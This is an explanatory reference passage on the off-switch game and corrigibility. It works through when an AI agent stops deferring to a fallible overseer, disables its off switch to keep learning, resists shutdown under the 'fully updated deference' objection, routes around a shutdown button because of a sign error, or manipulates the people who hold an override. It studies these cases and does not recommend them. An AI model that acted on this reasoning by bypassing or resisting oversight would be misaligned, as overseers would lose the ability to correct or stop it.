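With γ = 0.9, the agent must stop asking by the time p passes 0.98. In the full solution, it stops a little earlier, at 0.96, when it has heard two more approvals than refusals. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.998. The agent drops the action if p falls below a similar limit near zero. As long as her answers remain informative, p moves towards 1 if the action is good and towards 0 if it is bad, so it eventually crosses one of the limits. If the agent expects her to repeat her first answer, right or wrong, asking again does not change p.

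Three agents show what patience is worth. The first treats her answers as binding for the round but never learns from them.

| Agent | Acts alone after | Drops the action after | If the action is bad | Long-run average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never learns | never | never | performs it in 20% of rounds | 4.00 |
| looks one round ahead | 1 more approval than refusals | 2 more refusals than approvals | 24% chance of performing it forever | 4.76 |
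| looks ahead with γ = 0.9 | 2 more approvals | 3 more refusals | 6% chance of performing it forever | 5.67 |

A perfectly informed agent would average 6. Asking forever is the worst policy for the overseer here, and it isn't especially safe either, because each round depends on a single unreliable answer. The patient agent combines several answers before it commits. An agent can therefore defer less over time without becoming less safe, provided it is right about how often the overseer errs and whether her errors are independent.

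*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a model with many possible actions. In each of a series of independent rounds, a human orders the agent to take a particular action. Her preferences are a fixed set of weights on the actions' features, and she is more likely to err when the actions are close in value. The agent infers the weights from her orders and decides each time whether to obey. The best possible agent always obeys if and only if she is rational. If she isn't, an agent whose estimate of the weights converges on the truth eventually obeys only her optimal orders.

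In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the agent obeyed less as it learned, and it earned more reward than an agent that obeyed every order. When the human's orders were noisier, the agent could gain more from disobeying in the long run, but it also learned more slowly. The agent in this model receives orders without penalty, whether or not it asks for them. If it trusts its own estimate too soon, it therefore keeps receiving evidence against that estimate, whereas the agent in the running example stops receiving evidence when it stops asking.

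### Beliefs on a continuous scale

The two-valued example might seem to owe its sudden stop to the fact that the action has only two possible values. A Gaussian belief gives the same result. Suppose that the agent's belief about the worth of a repeated action starts with mean 1 and variance 4. In each round, whatever the agent does, the overseer also rates the action, and her rating equals its true worth plus random noise with variance 4. After t ratings, the variance of the agent's belief is

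σ² = 4/(1 + t).

Suppose the ratings average out so that the mean stays at 1, and her noise when she decides whether to allow the action is β = 0.5. After t ratings, the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), becomes 1 ≤ 4/(1 + t). The agent strictly prefers to defer after zero, one or two ratings, is indifferent after three, and bypasses her from the fourth onward. After the fourth rating, it still gives the action about a 13 percent chance of being harmful.

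The mean has not changed, so the agent has only become more certain of what it already believed about the action. With a mean of 0.1, it would have kept deferring until the fortieth rating, while with a mean of 4 it would have been indifferent before the first. The agent therefore stops consulting her sooner about actions it expects to matter more.

If the overseer is perfect, however, Δ, the incentive to defer, is never negative. With the same Gaussian belief, Δ falls from 0.40 before any ratings to 0.06 after four, and it approaches zero as ratings accumulate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same decline in the original game, where Δ goes to zero as the agent's uncertainty does. In the two-valued example, a single answer from a perfect overseer removes all the agent's uncertainty, so Δ is then zero and the agent is indifferent between asking and acting on what it knows.

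So learning alone never gives an agent a reason to bypass a perfect overseer. But an incentive of 0.06 is easy to outweigh.

### When questions cost something

People have to stop what they are doing to read a proposal and think about it, and the agent has to wait while they do. Let each question cost c, in the same units as the action's worth. In the two-valued example, looking one round ahead, asking then pays only while

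ε + c/10 < p < 1 − ε − c/10.

The cost narrows the band from both sides. With ε = 0.2 and no cost, the agent asks when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With c = 1, it asks only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. It still asks at the starting value of 0.6, but a single refusal now lowers p to 0.273, which is below the band, so the agent drops the action. It drops a good action 20 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent with no cost. At c = 2 the agent is indifferent about asking even its first question, and at c = 3 the band closes.

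A cost of asking also makes the incentive to defer to a perfect overseer negative where it would otherwise be zero. In the Gaussian case with a perfect overseer, a cost of 0.1 stops the agent asking after three ratings. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the cost is proportional to the length of the human's messages about her preferences. She has already sent those messages when the agent moves, so their cost is the same for every option, and only the one extra message that deferring requires counts against deferring. They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise communication with the agent.

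The total value lost to asking depends on whether the agent can reuse the answers. An agent that faces the same action every round asks a few times and then stops, but one that faces a new action every round has to start again each time. With c = 1, asking every round still yields more than acting without permission, 4 − 1 = 3 per round against 2. Over a thousand rounds, though, the questions subtract 1,000 from the total. If a household robot consults its owner before it lifts each cup or wipes each plate, the demand on her attention could easily outweigh the value of the help. An agent that takes this into account will sometimes act without asking, even though it is unsure that she would approve.

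Whether such an agent counts as corrigible depends on why it stopped asking. Suppose that the overseer is perfect, p = 0.95 and c = 1. The agent doesn't ask, because asking would gain it only 0.5, which is less than c. If she notices what it is doing and tells it to stop, it learns that the action is bad and has a reason to stop. Suppose instead that she errs one time in five, p = 0.857 and c = 0. If she tells this agent to stop, p falls only to 0.6. Acting for another round is still worth 2, so the agent would rather carry on. Both agents bypass her in the off-switch game's terms, but only the second has a reason to resist an order it didn't ask for.

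### What could keep the agent uncertain

So far the action's worth has stayed the same in every round. But people change their minds, and an agent that knows this can't treat an old approval as permanent. Suppose that between rounds the action's worth switches between +10 and −10 with probability δ. If the agent hears nothing new, its p then drifts back towards 0.5. Take δ = 0.05, an overseer who errs one time in five, and an agent that looks one round ahead. After an approval, the agent's p is 0.857. In the next round p falls to 0.821, and the agent acts alone. In the round after that p falls to 0.789, and the agent asks again.

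If her preferences change often enough, the agent never stops asking. For the agent that looks one round ahead, this happens when

δ ≥ ε(1 − ε),

which is 0.16 here. At that rate, even an unbroken run of approvals can't carry its confidence above 0.8 by the start of the next round. The better the overseer is, the less change it takes. If she errs one time in a hundred, a change of mind about once in a hundred rounds is enough.

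Relying on changing preferences has a drawback that the formula leaves out, since it treats δ as fixed and the agent can't affect it. Neth points out that a proposal might itself change what a person wants, and that an agent might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy, but he sets both complications aside. An agent that could influence her preferences might also make them more stable so that it could ask her fewer questions.

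New kinds of action are a more dependable source of uncertainty. If nothing the agent has learned is relevant to the next action, it starts again from p = 0.6 and has its full incentive to ask. But most new situations somewhat resemble old ones, so the agent has to judge when an earlier answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent must ask when some mistakes are irreparable, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

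In their model, the agent meets a sequence of situations and may ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Even a small risk is therefore unacceptable if it never goes away. The agent never observes the payoffs. It can only assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the distance between the two situations limits the possible loss of safety.

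Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption alone isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also give an algorithm that avoids this outcome when the mentor follows a rule from a known class that a learner could master in the standard setting, where mistakes are recoverable. With this algorithm, the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds.

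The class of rules must meet demanding conditions. A rule with a single cut-off, such as treating a patient whenever a reading exceeds some level, is too hard to learn if an adversary can pick each situation exactly. It becomes learnable if the adversary can only set the probability of each situation and can't concentrate too much probability on a few.

The algorithm asks because its designers made it ask. An agent that maximises expected value might not choose to ask as often. In Neth's example, an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is quite confident that people would accept this, and it thinks they might give a misleading answer if asked, so it goes ahead without asking.

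A designer could try to keep the agent asking by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. The agent in the earlier table that never learns is an extreme case. It holds p at 0.6, asks forever, and averages 4 per round, compared with 5.67 for the patient learner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a milder version of this loss when a designer inflated the agent's uncertainty about a customer's tastes. An agent that gives too little weight to what a customer has told it is more likely to propose the wrong action. The customer can veto it, but in the off-switch game she cannot tell the agent which other action she would have preferred.

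## Would the agent rather learn elsewhere than be switched off?

In the off-switch game, the agent learns what the overseer wants only from her decision to allow an action or stop it. A real assistant could also read her messages, look at what she bought last year, or find out how other people liked the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that such an agent might disable its off switch and learn from such sources instead, but they did not work out when it would. The calculations below work this out for the running example and are original to this reference unless a source is named.

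### A second source of evidence

The action is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the overseer errs one time in five in either direction. Suppose that the agent can also get a free private signal of whether the action is good. The signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the overseer's errors. If the agent acts exactly when the signal is good, it expects

10 × (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 5,

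compared with 4 from deferring to the overseer and 2 from acting with no evidence.

If the agent looks at the signal first, it has no reason to ask her afterwards. A good signal raises p, the probability that the action is good, from 0.6 to 0.931, so acting is worth 8.62 and deferring only 7.31. A bad signal lowers p to 0.143, so deferring is worth −0.57 and staying off is worth 0. The agent therefore acts after a good signal and stays off after a bad one. Even if it could ask her without being bound by her answer, the answer wouldn't change either choice, because p would still be 0.77 after a good signal and a refusal, and only 0.40 after a bad signal and an approval.

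With a more reliable overseer, asking becomes worthwhile again:

| Overseer's error rate | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | act | stay off | 5.00 |
| 10% | act | ask | 5.18 |
| 5% | ask | ask | 5.50 |
| 0% | ask | ask | 6.00 |

A perfect overseer adds 1 to what the agent could get from the signal alone, because she corrects the one signal in ten that is wrong and each correction is worth 10. If she errs 10 percent of the time, the agent asks her only about actions that its own evidence counts against. She can then rescue a good action the agent would have dropped, but she cannot stop a bad one it is about to take.

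So far the agent has no reason to disable the switch. In the off-switch game the overseer presses only in reply to a proposal, so the agent can look at the signal before it proposes anything. It's different if she might press while the agent is still gathering evidence. Suppose that she decides before the signal arrives, with her usual error rate, and that a press ends the run. The agent's best plan is then to act only if she leaves it on and the signal is good, which is worth

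10 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 4.24.

Disabling the switch and following the signal is worth 5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.76 to disable it. If it must choose between a switch that works from the start and no switch at all, it keeps the switch only if she is wrong less often than the signal.

### Uncertainty as a reason to investigate

The private signal is a simple case of the objection in the Arbital article on fully updated deference, that an uncertain agent does better to investigate than to accept shutdown. In the article's example, an agent is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that people know. Shutdown is worth more than zero here, because people then pursue the right goal themselves, though perhaps less capably than the agent would. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. The agent achieves 10 by working on the right goal and nothing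 by working on a wrong one, while people working without it achieve 6. The agent starts on the first goal and sees its programmers heading for the switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right.

| What the agent does next | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| carries on with the first goal | 0 |
| picks one of the other two | 5 |
| divides its effort between them | 5 |
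| accepts shutdown | 6 |
| stays on, finds out which goal is right, and pursues it | 10 |

Without the option in the last row, the agent accepts shutdown even though it is more capable than the people who would take over. Shutdown also becomes more attractive relative to guessing as the number of possible goals grows. With ten goals left instead of two, a guess is worth only 1, so the agent would accept shutdown even if people could achieve only 2. But the option in the last row is worth 10 however many goals there are, as long as the agent can find the right one. If its investigation succeeds with probability r and is otherwise worth 0, the agent prefers to stay on whenever 10r > 6.

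An agent can have a reason to protect itself from shutdown before it has finished learning. If it foresees that it will know the right goal next year, shutdown today would prevent it from using that knowledge.

The agent doesn't have to become certain, either. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reproduces an exchange between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, MIRI, put forward the objection. Yudkowsky says that an agent stops exploring when it "doesn't expect it can gather further evidence to resolve its remaining uncertainty". It then averages over that uncertainty. In the running example, an agent at p = 0.6 with nothing more to learn acts for an expected payoff of 2, as it would if it knew that the action was worth 2.

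Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice. If an agent can't learn any more about its uncertain rewards, replacing them with their averages doesn't change its behavior. The agent in their paper behaves differently from one with a fixed goal because it learns something new from a press of the switch. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it learns nothing from a press and is in the same position as the coffee-fetching robot.

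The Arbital article argues that the obvious ways to prevent the agent from ever completing its investigation are self-defeating. If designers make the agent believe that watching people won't reveal the right goal, it must also believe that what people do has little connection with that goal, so it has no reason to expect good results from them after a shutdown. Designers could instead make it believe that people's behaviour is uninformative because it serves all the remaining goals fairly well, but then a more capable agent can probably find a plan that serves all of them better. If no possible observation bears on which goal is right, the agent averages over the goals.

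Designers want an agent that expects its own judgement to be worse than theirs even after it has considered all the evidence. But anything that convinces the agent of this is itself evidence, so the agent updates on it, revises its plan, and then prefers the revised plan to shutdown.

However, the comparison in the table depends on what people would do after the shutdown. They might repair the agent and switch it back on, and then shutdown could be worth much more than 6. If the agent's own investigation would find the right goal eight times in ten, and the repaired agent would have the right goal nine times in ten, shutdown is worth 9 and investigating is worth 8. An agent more capable than people would therefore resist only if it also expected to find the right goal about as reliably as people could give it to the repaired agent. The objection is strongest for an agent that is good at learning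 or believes it is.

### When deference no longer helps the human

The best reply is that deference will end but that this isn't bad. If the agent shares the overseer's payoff and its model of her is right, it stops deferring only when she is better off on average without being asked. In the private signal example, when the agent follows the signal instead of deferring to an overseer who errs one time in five, bad actions fall from 8 to 4 percent of cases and good ones rise from 48 to 54 percent, so the overseer herself would choose the agent that follows the signal.

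Such an agent would also have good reason to learn thoroughly before acting on a large scale. Suppose it expects to be useful for a billion years. Spending the first thousand years on a single question would use a millionth of that time. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one in a million chance that the answer will double the value of the remaining years. An agent reasoning this way won't settle an important question on weak evidence while better evidence is available.

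In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Russell adds that MIRI's extra option, to stay on and keep observing, is an action that the agent can propose. The overseer might object to it, for example because the agent is using up scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. According to Russell, the agent will therefore ask first, unless it is certain what the overseer will decide, in which case it is indifferent. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with letting the agent do it.

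This reply works if the overseer is a good judge of whether the agent should keep observing. Suppose observing lets the agent use the private signal, worth 5, but has a 5 percent chance of also doing 15 units of damage, a net loss of 10. Observing without permission is then worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25. If the overseer always knows whether observing is harmful, asking her raises this to 4.75, so the agent asks. But if she is wrong one time in five, and a refusal switches the agent off, asking is worth only 3.7, so the agent observes without permission despite knowing it might cause harm. Treating observation as an action therefore brings back the original game, including its problem with fallible overseers.

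Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about what would count as success. Russell defends learning human preferences as real progress over writing them down. He compares it to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But his side distinguishes between a corrigible agent, which people can stop if it goes wrong, and a "sovereign", an agent so good that nobody would need to stop it. He argues that a perfect rule for learning preferences would produce a good sovereign, but still not an agent that lets people switch it off.

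Here the reply seems to concede the objection. It gives people a reason to be content with an agent that no longer defers if they know its model is right, but they wanted a switch in case the model is wrong. In the example with the private signal, the overseer would say "no" to an action with a good signal in 14 percent of cases. The agent would be right to go ahead in 77 percent of these, and in the rest it would do harm that she would have prevented. She can't tell which kind of case she is in and has no say in either. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is ultimately about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected.

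The reply also assumes that someone can build an agent with explicit probabilities over what people might want. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to build this structure into a system trained by deep learning. Russell answers that this is a problem for systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Neth similarly notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value.

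*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls an agent settled only if it expects that an override would neither reveal anything about its goal nor correct its errors in pursuing it. For a settled agent, the possibility of an override can only be a disadvantage, unless its goal depends on the welfare of the people who can override it. An agent that knows exactly what people want but might misjudge how to achieve it is not settled, so it can still benefit from oversight.

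Clark also argues that a settled agent has subtler ways to avoid being switched off than disabling the switch. It could influence the people who hold the override, or make itself indispensable, so that they never use it. An agent whose goal is human welfare can't coherently destroy humanity, but it could do either of these things without making the population as a whole much worse off. We don't know how many real systems are settled in this sense, and Clark describes the part about competence as untested.

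### Good's theorem and agents that avoid evidence

The argument from full updating depends on an agent that is keen to learn. Neth questions whether it would be, because Good's theorem, that free evidence never has negative expected value, holds only under certain conditions. Besides being certain to update correctly, the agent must maximise expected payoff, and learning must change neither the acts available to it nor what they are worth. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions:

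- The agent's acts must not affect which state of the world it is in. This often fails in games, where more information can lower a player's expected payoff.
- The agent must be dynamically consistent, so that it later carries out the plan that it now thinks best.
- Its prior probabilities must be proper, which means that they sum to one, and countably additive, which extends the ordinary rule for adding probabilities to infinitely many exclusive possibilities.

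Neth's first objection concerns the agent's decision rule and its certainty about its own updating. To see why the certainty matters, suppose that the agent can get a perfect signal for free, but thinks that with probability m it will react to the signal backwards, acting when it should stop and stopping when it should act. Looking at the signal is then worth 10(p − m), and acting without looking is worth 10(2p − 1). The agent refuses to look whenever

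m > 1 − p.

At p = 0.95, a 6 percent chance of reacting backwards is enough to make the agent refuse to look. At p = 0.6, the agent would have to expect to react backwards more than 40 percent of the time, so this risk matters mainly to a confident agent. The condition is the same as the one for bypassing an overseer who errs at rate m, except that the errors are now the agent's own.

Neth gives two reasons why a capable agent might have such doubts. First, no algorithm can update exactly in every case when quantities vary continuously. Even approximate updating can be intractable, and it would still leave some chance of error. Second, an advanced agent would know that it is a physical system whose updating can break down.

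An agent that doesn't maximise expected value can also avoid free evidence, even when it is certain to update correctly. Neth's main example is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a decision theory that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that improvement. At p = 0.95, acting could yield −10 or +10, so its value under this rule is −10 + 20 × 0.95² = 8.05.

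Now offer this agent a free signal that is wrong 10 percent of the time. After a bad signal p is 0.68, and by the same rule acting is worth −0.79, so the agent would stay off. It would act only after a good signal. Before it looks, it therefore faces a 0.5 percent chance of −10, an 85.5 percent chance of +10, and otherwise 0. The value of this prospect is

−10 + 10 × 0.995² + 10 × 0.855² = 7.21.

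That is less than 8.05, so the agent prefers not to look. It dislikes the risk that a misleading signal will lead it to reject a good action. An agent that maximised expected value would act whatever the signal was, so it would gain nothing from looking but would have no reason to avoid it.

Agents with imprecise probabilities, which use a range when they lack grounds for a single number, also sometimes avoid free evidence. One response is that designers shouldn't build such agents if they are dangerous. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but considers it a significant drawback if agents can't share the risk attitudes of the people they act for.

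### Evidence that may mislead

Neth's second objection applies even to an agent that satisfies every condition of Good's theorem. The agent hears what the overseer says, which may differ from what she wants. In the hotel booking example, that difference was enough to make a confident assistant book without asking. Some causes look fixable, such as a noisy channel that turns a "yes" into a "no". It is harder to prevent the errors that arise when people lie about their preferences, deceive themselves about them, or misstate them for strategic reasons.

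A designer might program the agent to treat every answer as accurate. Neth doubts that this would be feasible, depending on how the agent is trained, and thinks it would make the agent much less useful. To play the board game *Diplomacy* well, for example, an agent has to consider that other players may be misleading it. An agent that could not consider that people may be misleading it about what they want would do badly at many real tasks, so people would be unlikely to use it for important ones.

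As the hotel example showed, the overseer's errors stop a confident agent from asking her, but only if her answer is binding. If the agent is free to ignore her answer, it would refuse to listen only for the reasons in Neth's first objection. The two arrangements have the same result in the original game, because an agent that trusts her completely would always do as she says.

Neth's paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but it answers some likely objections. Critics might say that the error rate in the hotel example is too pessimistic, but a lower rate only means that the agent has to be more confident before it stops asking. They might also say that the agent would still defer in almost every case. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common for us to assume that failures would be rare.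 The point about misleading signals is weaker than it looks, because how often the agent fails to defer depends on how confident it usually is as well as on how often people mislead it, and nobody has measured both for a realistic agent.

Neth presents the outcome as a dilemma for attempts to prove that an AI system will be beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to the overseer's preferences, yield strong theorems about agents that may never exist, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but prove little about them. He leaves open whether there is a useful set of assumptions between the two. The rule that the agent defers while ε < p < 1 − ε is a modest candidate. It allows for a fallible overseer and specifies exactly when she loses her veto, but people could rely on it only if they knew how often she errs and how confident the agent will become.

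## What if the agent learns from a wrong model?

An agent that defers while ε < p < 1 − ε needs to know how often the overseer errs (ε) and how likely the action is to be good (p). It gets both from its own model. If the model is wrong, the agent can become confident of something false and therefore stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an agent overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct". The calculations below, which use the running example, are again this reference's own.

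Some wrong models do little harm in the long run. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer errs 20 percent of the time when she actually errs 40 percent of the time. She still approves a good action more often than she refuses it, so after many independent answers the agent correctly concludes that the action is good. But it becomes confident too quickly, putting p at 0.857 after one approval when the correct figure is 0.69.

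Suppose the action is bad but the harm is hard to see, so she approves it 60 percent of the time. The agent's model contains only good actions, which she approves 80 percent of the time, and bad ones, which she approves 20 percent of the time. Her actual approval rate matches neither, but it is closer to the rate for good actions. After 60 approvals and 40 refusals, the agent's odds that the action is good have grown by a factor of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The agent is now practically certain that a harmful action is good, and more answers in the same proportion will make it more certain.

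### Where the posterior settles

A model is misspecified if it leaves out the truth, so no amount of updating within it can get there. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's probabilities concentrate on a limited set of hypotheses. That set contains only the true hypothesis if the model is correct, and otherwise contains the least bad hypotheses available, of which there may be more than one.

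*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains what "least bad" means here. Let q(x) be the true probability of each answer x, and h(x) the probability that a hypothesis gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

D = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / h(x) ),

and the learner ends up believing the hypothesis with the smallest D. In the example, D is 0.105 for "good" and 0.382 for "bad". The difference, 0.277, is the average amount that each answer adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of "good". The agent's confidence therefore grows at a rate that depends only on how the two hypotheses compare with each other. It would grow in the same way if one of them were true.

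The posterior may never settle. If the overseer approves the bad action exactly half the time, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the surplus of approvals over refusals drifts up and down like the surplus of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. The agent swings between near certainty that the action is good and near certainty that it is bad. Berk gives an example of a posterior that fails to converge in this way.

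An agent's own choices can also affect which hypothesis it comes to believe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose mix of actions shifts over time, where the hypothesis closest to the truth depends on that mix. An agent that asks mostly about simple proposals might conclude that its overseer is reliable, and assume the same about complicated proposals, on which she isn't.

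### One mistake counted five times

An agent can also go wrong even when it knows the overseer's error rate exactly. Suppose she errs 20 percent of the time, as the agent believes, but she judges each action only once and then repeats that answer, right or wrong. The agent treats her answers as independent. It starts at p = 0.6 and hears five approvals of the same action. Each approval multiplies its odds by four, taking them from 1.5 to 1,536, which puts p at 0.9993. The last four approvals contain no new information, so the correct odds are 6 and the correct p is 0.857.

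The difference matters most when the stakes are lopsided. Let a good outcome gain 10 and a bad one cost 100. The agent values acting at

10 × 0.9993 − 100 × 0.0007 ≈ +9.9,

but the true value is

10 × 0.857 − 100 × 0.143 ≈ −5.7.

With these stakes, acting is worth more than doing nothing only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent's estimate of p is far above that threshold, but the true value is below it.

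An off switch won't help while the overseer is still making her mistake, because she would approve the action a sixth time. But suppose she reconsiders the action, notices the harm and orders the agent to stop. Her order lowers the agent's p only to 0.997, so the agent still values continuing at +9.7. She would have to refuse four times before the agent had any reason to stop.

Real feedback contains errors of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's condition while rating can push these choices in a consistent direction, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share the bias. It illustrates this with a shift from a 50 to a 53 percent chance of preferring one response. In the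 running example, if a shift of that size makes 53 percent of 10,000 answers approvals, there are 600 more approvals than refusals, and an agent that treats the answers as independent becomes certain that the action is good. The paper also cites evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging several judges suppresses errors that only one judge makes but can't remove an error they all share. Language models used as judges often share errors, even when they come from different providers.

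### Carey's sign error

In the examples so far, the agent misreads the overseer's answers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent that reads them correctly but has a mistake in its code. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older name for assistance games, in which a human and an agent share a payoff that only the human fully knows.

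Carey adapts a model by Milli and colleagues in which the agent learns from the human's orders and decides each time whether to obey. They call it a supervision POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) because the agent can't see everything that affects its payoff. Here the agent knows the general form of the human's reward function but not the value of one parameter, θ. It assumes that she gives the best order, apart from random mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Carey allows the agent's copy of the reward function to be wrong and adds a shutdown action that is available only in certain "button states".

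The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can choose a risky path or a safe one. With probability 0.9 its copy of the reward function is correct. With probability 0.1 the copy contains a sign error, so that it reads 2 + 52θ where it should read 2 − 52θ:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, reward according to the faulty copy | 2 | 54 |
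| Safe path, either copy | 1 | 1 |

By the faulty copy, the risky path beats the safe one whatever θ is. The human's orders can change only what the agent believes about θ, so nothing she orders can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the agent has the faulty copy and θ is 1, and she loses 50. These cases alone contribute −2.5 to her expected payoff, and since she can never gain more than 2 in the rest, no policy of hers has a positive expected result. If every other case goes as well as it can, her expected payoff is

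0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button halfway along the risky path makes no difference if the agent decides for itself whether to obey. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty copy values carrying on at either 2 or 54. The agent treats the order as evidence, as it should in the off-switch game, but no evidence could make it prefer shutdown.

Carey then considers an agent that is hard-coded to shut down when ordered but otherwise chooses as before. The human can now order the agent to take the safe path at the start and to shut down if it reaches the button. A correct agent takes the safe path, for a payoff of 1. A faulty agent takes the risky path and the human switches it off, for a payoff of 0. Her expected payoff is 0.9.

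This success depends on the agent having to pass the button. If a faulty agent can go around the button, it will. Under its copy of the reward function, carrying on is always better than shutdown, so it expects the human to order a shutdown only by mistake, which would be rare. Going around the button removes that small risk, and the expected loss returns to 2.5.

Two ways of adjusting the agent's rewards also fail. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty agent stop, but it makes the correct one stop too, so the human gets nothing. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version, a good result then depends on a trivial difference. The agent accepts the button if avoiding it would leave the agent slightly worse off, but avoids it if it would gain anything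 at all by doing so, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey chose these numbers to make the point, and they give no idea how often such errors occur. The sign error is fatal because the agent gives it no probability at all. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability q to having the sign wrong, and that the human orders a shutdown by mistake once in 300 times. If the sign is right, carrying on is worth 28 on average. If it is wrong and θ is 1, carrying on costs 50 and she will almost always order a shutdown. Setting aside anything it learned from her earlier orders, the agent then does better to obey when

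q × 0.5 × 50 > (1 − q) × 28/300,

which holds once q is above 0.4 percent. So a very small doubt is enough to make the agent obey, but designers can build in doubt only about errors they have thought of.

For this reason, Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on a correct prior, a correct reward function and a correct list of actions. People need the button when other safeguards have failed, and the agent may be ignoring them because one of these parts is wrong. He proposes a module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the agent does, with code short and simple enough to verify rigorously. Even if much of the agent's model is wrong, the rest of the agent should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. The example with the second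 route shows that a verified module is not enough alone, because the faulty agent leaves the module intact and avoids the states where it works.

### When should the agent trust its own inference?

Milli and colleagues use a short proof to argue that an agent should sometimes disobey. Their agent estimates the weights that the human puts on the actions' features, and picks the action that is best under its average estimate. In expectation, it does at least as well as an agent that obeys every order, since it could always have picked the action the human ordered. Carey points out that the proof assumes the agent's posterior over those weights is correct.

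Milli and colleagues tested agents that learn from a wrong model of the human. Misjudging how noisy her orders are doesn't harm an agent that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes her past orders most probable. The error multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the agent ranks actions as it would have anyway. An agent that combines her orders with prior beliefs about the weights would perform best if its model were right, but it is more sensitive to a wrong one. Its prior fixes the scale of the weights, so misjudging the noise can change its ranking.

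*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similarly hopeful result for learning from demonstrations. If the demonstrator acts more randomly than the learner assumes, or less randomly, this only rescales the reward it learns. A demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal causes only a limited error.

Rescaling also leaves the decision to defer unchanged, provided that asking carries no penalty and everything the agent believes comes from the overseer's choices. In the condition |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), the agent's estimate, its uncertainty and the noise it attributes to her all grow by the same factor, so the condition holds or fails as before. A fixed penalty for asking does not grow with them, so rescaling can then change the decision. An agent that thinks she is twice as noisy as she is will infer that she cares twice as much. The same penalty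 then looks half as large relative to what she cares about, so the agent asks more often.

Getting the features wrong is more dangerous. Suppose the agent knows about two features and sees three options, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both. The human orders the middle option because it is the quietest, but the agent has no feature for noise. No weights on the two features it knows would make the middle option best, so it disobeys her from the first order. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient agent. Agents with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but eventually reached the best possible result. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent too many features rather than too few.

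It also proposes a way for the agent to detect missing features. During a trial period, the agent obeys every order. After each one, it calculates the maximum likelihood weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. If the agent has the right features, they almost always would, because nearly any sensible order is the best choice under some set of weights. If too many orders fail the test, the agent concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. With a trial of ten orders, an agent using this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

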